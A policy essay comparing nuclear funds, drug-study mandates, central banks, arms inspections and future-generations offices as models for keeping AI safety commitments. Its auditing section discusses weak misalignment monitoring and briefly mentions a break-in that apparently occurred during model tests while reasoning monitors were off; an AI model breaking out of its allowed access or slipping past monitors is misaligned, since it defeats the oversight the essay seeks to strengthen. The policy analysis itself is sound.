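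### Money that managers can't reach

A nuclear power station earns money for about 40 years and then costs money for decades while workers dismantle it. Its owner may be bankrupt by then, so many governments require owners to pay into a separate fund while the station is running.

Britain set up such a fund in 1996 for British Energy's power stations. The fund survived the company's near-collapse in 2002 and its sale to the French company EDF in 2009. Five trustees, three of them appointed by the government, held the money, so managers could not spend it on anything else.

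The fund still did not have enough money. In *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022), the UK's National Audit Office put the cost of dismantling seven of the stations at £23.5 billion, nearly double the 2004–05 estimate. The fund held £14.8 billion in March 2021. The government had guaranteed to cover any shortfall, so taxpayers contributed £10.7 billion over two years.

The fund therefore does well on three of the four questions. The owner couldn't release itself, accountants could see the shortfall, and the fund outlasted the people who created it. But the owner lost little when the money ran short, because of the guarantee.

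A full fund doesn't ensure that anyone does the work, either. From 1983, American nuclear utilities paid the federal government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to dispose of their waste. The balance grew to more than $40 billion, but the government never opened a permanent storage site, and in 2013 a court ordered it to stop charging the fee. Unlike the people who may live near that waste in a thousand years, the utilities had contracts, which required the government to start collecting waste in 1998. They sued and have recovered more than $10 billion.

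#### Insurance that makes rivals watch each other

US law also requires nuclear operators to buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others operate safely.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the American limit. A worse accident could exceed that limit several times over. In 2023 the Japanese government expected compensation for the Fukushima disaster to exceed nine trillion yen, or more than $60 billion. American victims would depend on Congress for any compensation above the limit.

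If frontier developers had to share one another's losses in this way, they would have a stronger reason to pay for safeguards they could all use. No pool could compensate anyone for human extinction, so this would work best for serious accidents after which courts and insurers still function.

#### A levy, a bond and an endowment

If a government charged frontier developers 0.5% of their revenue to pay for safety research, Anthropic alone would owe about $336 million a year, about 34 times the ceiling on this year's budget for the US testing centre. This assumes annual revenue of about $67 billion, four times Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

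If Anthropic's revenue halved, its levy payment would too, perhaps just as managers were cutting their own safety teams. The government could guard against this by spending half of the levy each year and saving the rest. If it saved $168 million a year for 20 years and earned 4% after inflation, it would have about $5 billion, which could then pay out about $200 million a year indefinitely. Developers could not opt out of the levy, and tax inspectors would notice if they didn't pay. A legislature could still abolish the levy, or spend the savings on something else, which would be tempting during a recession.

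A bond would suit a promise to monitor a particular model. A developer might deposit $500 million when it releases the model, then get back $50 million for each of the next ten years in which an external auditor confirms that it did the monitoring. If the deposit earns 4% and the developer could have earned 10% elsewhere, the bond would cost it $30 million in the first year and less each year after. The developer would lose $50 million for each year it skipped, so it would have a financial reason to continue as long as a year of monitoring cost less than that. If it went bankrupt, its creditors would have the same reason to keep the monitoring going, because they would want the rest of the deposit.

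Two developers have already promised very large charitable endowments. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation before the share sale, which would make the pledge worth at least $75 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could give away about $6.7 billion a year if it spent 4% of its holdings and could sell enough shares. It gave about $41 million in 2025, although it received its present stake only in October of that year.

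The Foundation lists "AI Resilience" as one of three initial programmes, alongside work such as curing diseases, so only part of the money will go to making AI safer. Both endowments also consist largely of the developer's own shares, so an AI disaster could destroy much of their value when safety researchers most needed the money.

### Studies that drug companies promise to do later

Drug regulators have long dealt with companies' promises to keep checking a product after people start using it. A company may test a new medicine on a few thousand patients, too few to reveal a side effect that harms one in 50,000. Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a manufacturer to study such risks after the medicine goes on sale. The agency sets deadlines, publishes the status of each study, and can impose fines.

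*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up studies that the FDA had required of companies, or agreed with them, in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies and had not started 20%. The rest were under way or delayed.

The FDA also approves some medicines early, based on an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients do better. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined all 278 applications approved this way since 1992. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Over four years, two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, had spent more than $18 billion on medicines with overdue trials.

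Some delays have innocent causes. Patients may not want to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug. But a company also earns money during the delay and risks losing its product when the trial ends. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, went on sale in 2011. Trial results reported in 2019 showed that it didn't work, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

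Only the regulator can release a company from these duties, and anyone can look up an overdue study. Because the duties are attached to the drug's licence, they also outlast the managers who accepted them. The weak point is that fines for failing to do a required safety study are capped at $10 million in a single proceeding, which is small compared with the sales of a successful drug.

These figures suggest that tracking leads companies to keep many of their promises, though often late. They don't show how many studies companies would have finished without tracking. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before the agency approves a drug early. An AI regulator could likewise block a release until the developer's monitors are running, since a company has the strongest reason to cooperate while it is waiting to sell its product.

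### Central banks and the missing target

A government that controls interest rates may cut them before an election to create a brief boom, and leave its successor with higher prices. Workers and lenders who expect this will demand higher wages and interest in advance, so inflation rises even if the boom never comes. Many countries have dealt with this problem, known as time inconsistency, by giving control of interest rates to a central bank whose leaders have fixed terms and can't easily be overruled by ministers.

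In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy and New Zealand, where governments had much more control over the central bank. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

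The economist Adam Posen objected that powerful opponents of inflation may be the reason some countries have both stable prices and independent central banks. If so, giving another country's central bank the same legal status might change little. Britain provided a better test on 6 May 1997, when a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, Mark Spiegel (1998) estimated from bond prices that investors' forecast of long-run inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks, before the newly independent bank had a record of controlling inflation.

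A determined government can still take back control. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and the bank could not resist the pressure. Inflation passed 80% in 2022, although energy prices and a falling currency also contributed.

An independent AI safety agency could have the same fixed terms as a central bank and a protected income, perhaps from a levy, but it would lack a target as clear as inflation. The Bank of England aims for 2% inflation, officials outside the bank measure it every month, and the governor must write a public letter if it misses the target by more than a percentage point. Everyone can therefore see whether the bank is failing, and a minister who interferes has to explain what then happens to prices.

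The number of recorded AI incidents would be a poor measure of an agency's work, since the agency could reduce it by looking less carefully. Catastrophes are too rare to be a good measure either. If a good agency cut the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 90% to 95%, so voters would probably see the same result from a good agency as from an idle one.

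The agency could instead have several narrower targets that outsiders could check, such as the share of planted attacks that each developer's monitors catch, or the number of days between an incident and its discovery. But a developer might get better at catching planted attacks without becoming safer. A missed target also would not anger voters the way rising prices do, so ministers could interfere with less political risk.

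People also disagree about the goal itself. Elected politicians should decide how much danger to accept in return for earlier medical advances. They could set the limit and leave the agency to judge whether a company has stayed within it.

### What an outside auditor has to see

An agency, trust or safety committee can act only on what it knows, and developers hold most of the evidence. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims Anthropic did not intend.

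METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. That reason will weaken as models improve, and METR placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

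METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An auditor therefore needs to see the uncut report and the records behind it. For monitoring, these include the alerts that reviewers dismissed, the incidents the company decided not to report, and a list of everywhere its staff use a model without monitors. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitors reading its models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, as Not For Private Gain noted. An auditor who looked only at those monitors' records would have found nothing wrong. Auditors also need to choose which records to examine, speak to staff in private,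 and try to get past the safeguards themselves.

It matters who pays the auditors. The White House accord lets each company hire its own, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can lead to false reports. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

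A levy could likewise pay AI auditors' fees, and a public body could assign the auditors to developers. Repeating the measurements would be harder because few people are qualified to assess a frontier model, and some of them have worked for the developer or hope to.

An auditor who gets access by invitation can lose it after a harsh report. A developer could make that harder by signing a multi-year contract that lets the auditor publish its main conclusions and announce any refusal of access. If the developer then refused access, it would lose customers' trust, even if nobody knew what it was hiding. A law requiring audits would bind later managers more firmly than a contract would.

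### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that is careful about safety and shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The agreement with California's Attorney General requires the company to publish this charter. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still holds to the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

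A condition is more useful if others can check it. In the earlier example, two developers each earn $6 billion if both stop and $3 billion if both continue, while a developer that continues alone earns $8 billion. Suppose these are yearly profits over five years, and each developer promises to stop for as long as the other verifiably does. If both keep their word, each earns $30 billion. If B cheats and A finds out after one year and starts again, B earns $20 billion, with $8 billion in the first year and $3 billion in each of the next four.

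Inspectors have to detect cheating sooner when a secret lead is worth more. If the lead is worth $8 billion a year, B profits from cheating only if it can hide it for more than three years. If the lead were worth $14 billion a year, hiding it for about 17 months would be enough. If the lead could become permanent, even a few weeks might be enough.

Computer chips are the easiest thing to inspect, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional records of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check whether the records matched the developer's account of the training.

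Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden model. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10,000. But they can't sample chips that the country never registered, so an agreement would also have to track chips from the factory. It would have to cover the use of existing models too, because these can help developers speed up research without training a new one.

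Arms control treaties show how much inspection matters. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles being destroyed, and by 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

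Missiles are large and countable, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI falls between these cases. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need to get inside, and governments would worry that the inspectors might steal model weights or military secrets.

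Even a treaty with good inspections can end. The United States left the 1987 agreement in August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile and giving the required six months' notice. Other states could use those six months to prepare, but a similar notice period in an AI agreement might be too short, because the departing country could spend it assembling chips and data and start training a much stronger model on the day it left. The agreement would work better if inspectors kept their access until the notice expired and the other members could resume their own work as soon as a country announced it was leaving.

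## Institutions and courts that speak for future people

People born in 2200 can't respond to a promise broken in 2026, as a country can by restarting its own work when its partner leaves a treaty. They also can't object when a minister releases a company from its promise. Some countries have therefore appointed people to speak for future generations, and some courts have let living claimants challenge decisions whose worst effects will come later.

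These bodies have very different powers. The table shows what each kind of body could do if its powers covered AI and a frontier developer deleted the weekly check from its safety framework. The real examples dealt mostly with legislation, public services and the environment.

| Kind of body | What it could do about the deleted check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Publish a report criticising the change | Finland's parliamentary committee, Wales's commissioner |
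| Body that can delay | Hold up the change while it prepares an opinion | Israel's commission |
| Body that can sue | Ask a judge to order the developer to resume the checks | Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations |
| Court | Require lawmakers to fix a law that permits the change, if it threatens the rights of people now alive | Germany's Constitutional Court |

### Israel, Hungary and Finland

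Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head, Shlomo Shoham, had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. He could demand information from state agencies and give opinions on bills, and the World Future Council (2016) reports that the commission could also initiate bills.

His most important power was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) explains that he claimed this right even when the law set the Knesset a deadline, which gave him an informal veto. If a bill had to pass by 31 March and he asked for three weeks on 20 March, members would have to bargain with him or miss the deadline.

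Shoham rarely used the power formally. He wrote that a commissioner who delays bills "risks drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission the next year. Members disliked its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that an outsider was deciding what was morally good and bad, "depriving us of our role".

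Hungary gave its ombudsman a different power. He could tell a company to stop damaging the environment illegally and, if it did not, ask a court to make it stop and repair the damage. Parliament created the post in November 2007 by an almost unanimous vote and elected Sándor Fülöp to it in May 2008 for six years, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*.

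Hungary's new constitution ended the separate office on 1 January 2012 and put a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in charge, with a deputy for future generations who can only propose that the commissioner go to the Constitutional Court. Neither inherited the power to sue polluters. Fülöp had challenged the change in the Constitutional Court, but the new commissioner took over the case as his legal successor and did not pursue it, so the court rejected it. Fülöp resigned in 2012, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the ombudsman's office (AJBH).

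The weaker deputy has still influenced important decisions. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on an opinion from the commissioner and deputy in ruling that the state could not sell protected natural areas without legal guarantees for their preservation. In 2018 the court rejected a law allowing unlimited drilling of groundwater wells, after the country's president used the deputy's arguments in his petition. Both decisions drew on a clause in the new constitution that requires everyone to preserve natural resources for future generations. Fülöp had pressed for the constitution to mention future generations.

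Finland's Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, has lasted the longest of these bodies. It has 17 members, all members of parliament, and according to Krajnyák it works as a think tank on the future, science and technology. It can issue reports and send statements to other committees, but it can't stop a bill or investigate a ministry as an ombudsman could.

### Whether the Welsh Act changed decisions

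Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The Act now requires 55 public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to set objectives that serve seven national goals and to consider long-term needs when pursuing those objectives. It also created a commissioner, currently Derek Walker. His office gave expert advice 492 times in 2025–26, according to Future Generations Wales' *A year of impact powering change*.

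Walker's strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. The body under review must give him evidence and respond to his recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Commissioners had used this power only twice by March 2026, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out both reviews and told the committee that threatening one had sometimes been enough. Walker's office, Future Generations Wales, has since listed another review, of Project Ynni, in *Section 20 Review* (2026).

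The committee found some good practice but slow and uneven progress. Wales's Auditor General had reported in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. Several witnesses said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision. Others pointed out that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's language while working against its aims.

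The Act's effect is hard to measure. In 2019, for example, the Welsh Labour government cancelled an M4 relief road near Newport that Howe had opposed. The First Minister cited both cost and environmental damage, so he might have made the same decision without the Act.

In October 2026 a new government announced an 18-month study of road improvements there, according to *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study* (Nation.Cymru, 2026). *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that Walker had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". Later that month Labour itself was calling for a relief road, according to *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* (Groves, 2026). The cancellation has lasted seven years so far, but the Act doesn't stop later politicians from reopening the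 question.

Money for long-term purposes has also been hard to protect under the Act. Walker and the Auditor General both wanted the government to examine spending on prevention more closely, and Walker asked it to reserve a growing sum that bodies could spend only on prevention. The government refused, arguing that this would reduce those bodies' freedom to manage their own budgets. A fund for AI safety research would face the same objection from any department that had to give up money for it.

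### Why the stronger offices proved fragile

An office that delays bills annoys the legislators who decide whether to keep it. The people it protects can't vote for those legislators or campaign to save it. Israel's commission also had only one term to win allies, and the Knesset could abolish it without changing the constitution.

Hungary is weaker evidence that strong powers put an office at risk. The reform there merged four ombudsmen's offices, so it may not have been aimed at Fülöp in particular. Supporters of the merger argued that separate offices would interpret rights differently and come into conflict. Fülöp had also seldom used his power to sue polluters, because suing seemed to take over the work of the environmental authorities.

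Finland's committee is less likely to be abolished because its members belong to the parliament they advise, so nobody can accuse them of intruding on it. But survival is a poor measure of success, because few people have a reason to abolish an office that never stops anything.

The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, heard from two academics who cited Israel as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful. The committee recommended a middle course, in which the commissioner could take a public body to court but not issue orders himself. It also wanted the Senedd to take over his appointment and funding. Ministers currently control his budget, so they could weaken his office without repealing any of its powers, and a change in accounting rules had stopped him from saving money for section 20 reviews.

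### Germany's 2021 climate decision

A court can protect future interests without treating unborn people as claimants. In March 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on complaints about a 2019 climate law. The law required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but did not adequately plan the cuts after that.

The court started from an official advisory council's estimate that Germany could emit at most 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share to limit global warming. Emissions allowed up to 2030 would leave less than one billion tonnes, which Germany would use up in about two years at the rate allowed in 2030.

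The judges then found that the 2019 law already threatened the freedom of the people who had complained. Almost everything people do, from heating a home to running a business, still causes some emissions. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which the court took to include eventually reaching climate neutrality. If people use most of the budget before 2030, a later government will have to cut emissions so quickly that it severely restricts what everyone may do. Many of the complainants were young enough to live through those restrictions.

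The court found this part of the law unconstitutional and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the later cuts. It did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect the claimants' lives and health. The constitution's environmental clause mentions future generations, but the court treated the state's duty to people not yet born as giving nobody an individual right to sue. The claimants won because their own freedom was at stake. Krajnyák concludes from this and other climate cases that courts tend to be more receptive when claimants include children or young people.

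Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The ruling had forced lawmakers to make a plan but left them able to change it, and in 2024 they loosened the law by ending the binding yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport.

### Whether the reasoning carries over to AI

Nobody has agreed on a budget of harm for AI. A society could try to set one, for example by accepting at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. If releases up to 2030 used 0.9 percentage points, people after that would have only 0.1 left. But nobody can measure the risk of a release that precisely.

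Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere, so past emissions limit how much later people can emit. A gamble that turned out well, however, may leave no danger behind, so a government in 2031 could disregard the 0.9 points already risked and decide afresh how much risk to accept. A court would therefore have trouble saying that earlier releases had used up that government's freedom.

The German reasoning fits better when a decision makes AI harder to control later. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make dangerous viruses. Nobody can recall the weights, so a later government might have to inspect laboratories, restrict sales of equipment and monitor what people do on their own computers. A faster rollout can have a similar effect. If 10 of a country's 1,000 hospitals depend on a faulty AI system, the government can switch it off and move patients elsewhere,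 but if 900 do, switching it off might mean cancelling most operations.

A claimant would still need evidence that harsh restrictions were likely. The German judges had an international temperature goal and a published estimate of the remaining carbon budget, while forecasts of AI risk vary enormously. But the judges also held that lawmakers must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm, even when the science is uncertain. A court that accepted this reasoning could let parliament decide how much risk is acceptable but order it to plan, for instance by showing how hospitals would treat patients if they had to stop using an AI system.

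Other obstacles are legal. Many constitutions have no clause like Germany's. The German court was judging a law passed by its country's parliament, whereas a release by an American developer is a private decision in another country. Claimants would have to argue that their own state had failed to regulate the release, and the German court was more cautious about claims that the state had done too little to protect people. Developers and patients could also reply that restricting AI now would limit their freedom.

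### What international law says so far

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing law, and said states should give due regard to future generations when they make climate policy. It did not set out separate rights that someone could enforce on behalf of unborn people.

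The opinion isn't binding, but judges elsewhere can rely on it. The finding most relevant to AI may be that a state can breach its duties by failing to take reasonable care to regulate private emitters. A lawyer might argue that states must take similar care with AI developers whose systems could harm people abroad. But the court was applying climate treaties and long-established rules about environmental damage, and no comparable body of law exists for AI.

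The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, adopted by a group of legal experts in February 2023, go much further. They state that human rights law has no time limit and so covers people who do not yet exist, although nobody has a right to be born. Under them, giving future people's lives and rights less weight, including by discounting harm to them, is discrimination. That would rule out applying Nordhaus's 1.5% rate of impatience to deaths. The experts presented the principles as an account of what existing law implies, but no state has to accept their reading, and many governments would probably dispute it.

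States adopted the Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024. It calls for responsible and ethical use of science and technology, and commits governments to harness the benefits of new technologies while reducing the risks. A government could cite that wording to defend either releasing AI systems faster or pausing their release. The declaration is not a treaty, so no court can penalise a state for ignoring it.

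The declaration also did not create an office. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General suggested a High Commissioner for Future Generations, but according to Krajnyák, states had not acted on the idea by 2023. The declaration only took note of a later proposal for a special envoy. It scheduled a high-level meeting to review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

More has happened under the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted on the same day. It led to a scientific panel on AI and to the Geneva dialogue that Guterres opened in July 2026. These give governments information and a place to talk, but neither has the authority to hold a state to its promises.

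### Who can say what future people want

Walker's latest annual report, Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), begins with a foreword by Ameerah, an invented ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050. She thanks her predecessors for their difficult choices: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." The report uses her to make the future easier to imagine, which is a reasonable aim. But the office wrote her words, and she approves of its recommendations. Another writer could have invented a child who wished Wales had built the M4 relief road because her parents could not find work.

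Future people can't replace a commissioner who misrepresents them, as voters can replace a representative, and the commissioner will probably have retired before they are born. Nor can the commissioner ask them what they want, as a children's commissioner can ask children. The commissioner can speak confidently about their need for food, health and freedom from violence, but on questions such as roads or taxes may simply be giving a personal opinion.

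The Israeli member's complaint was therefore serious. If voters elect people to weigh present needs against future ones, an appointed official who can block the result takes some of that choice away from them. Defenders of these offices reply that the vote already left out people whom the decision will affect, and that the office partly corrects this fault in democracy.

Both sides could accept an office that makes legislators consider the future but leaves the decision to them. The office might have the right to request information, publish an opinion and ask for a short delay. To avoid Israel's problem, a law could limit the delay to 30 days and let parliament end it sooner by a recorded vote. Members could still ignore the advice, but they would have to answer to voters for doing so.

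Such an office might also be biased towards caution on AI. In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards exist (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity backed him because it wanted the centres' combined environmental impact assessed first (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Many of these offices grew out of environmental protection, where the usual danger is building too much too soon, so their staff may notice the water a data centre uses more readily than the medicines its computers might help to discover.

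The answer also depends on which future people the office represents. Suppose moving quickly would produce a cure in 2035 and moving carefully would produce it in 2045. Someone born in 2030 who falls ill at ten needs the faster option. Someone born in 2100 will have the cure either way, but could still suffer from an irreversible mistake made in haste. An office that represents only distant generations would tend to favour caution about irreversible steps, while one that also represents children of the next few decades would have to weigh the benefits of speed. A law creating the office should specify which generations it represents.

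### An office with a mandate over AI

An office for future generations could be useful without deciding how fast AI should develop. It could, for example, be given the modest power to demand a published reason whenever a developer or government withdraws a safety commitment. California's law already requires large developers to give a reason, but allows them to do so after the change.

The office could instead require 30 days' notice of the change. A developer that wanted to drop its weekly check would have to state what it had learned since making the promise, which models the change would affect, what would replace the check, and who had approved it. The office would publish its own assessment alongside the developer's statement. If the developer wrote that the checks had found nothing, the office could ask how many failures the checks had caught when engineers planted some on purpose.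 It could refer a false answer to the Attorney General. In an emergency, the developer could act at once and explain within a few days.

The same rule should apply to governments. A minister who cut a twenty-year monitoring programme would have to explain why before parliament voted on the budget. A good reason might be that a cheaper method caught more failures. The office would keep a public register of every promise, including voluntary pledges such as the White House accord, along with every revision and the reason for it, so that a later minister could not drop a promise without anyone noticing.

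The office could also look after the sealed archive of model weights and test records, and pay for studies of slow harms such as the effect of AI tutors on children's writing. It could ask for a short delay to get independent advice before a company published the weights of a powerful model. It could also submit opinions to courts, as Hungary's deputy does, without having to bring cases itself.

Some developers would respond by promising less, so that they had fewer dropped promises to explain. The office could discourage this by listing the subjects on which each company had made no commitment. It would also need to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, perhaps by publishing a summary of each explanation and keeping the full version in the archive.

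To survive, the office would need support from outside the government that created it. Parliament could require a two-thirds vote to appoint its head, as Hungary does, and set its budget for several years at a time. Even then, a future parliament could probably abolish it.

Its powers would also have to cover the companies concerned. The Welsh Act binds public bodies, so Walker can ask a health board why it bought an AI system, but he can't make the developer explain why it stopped checking the model. A legislature with authority over the developer, such as California's or the European Union's, would have to create that power.
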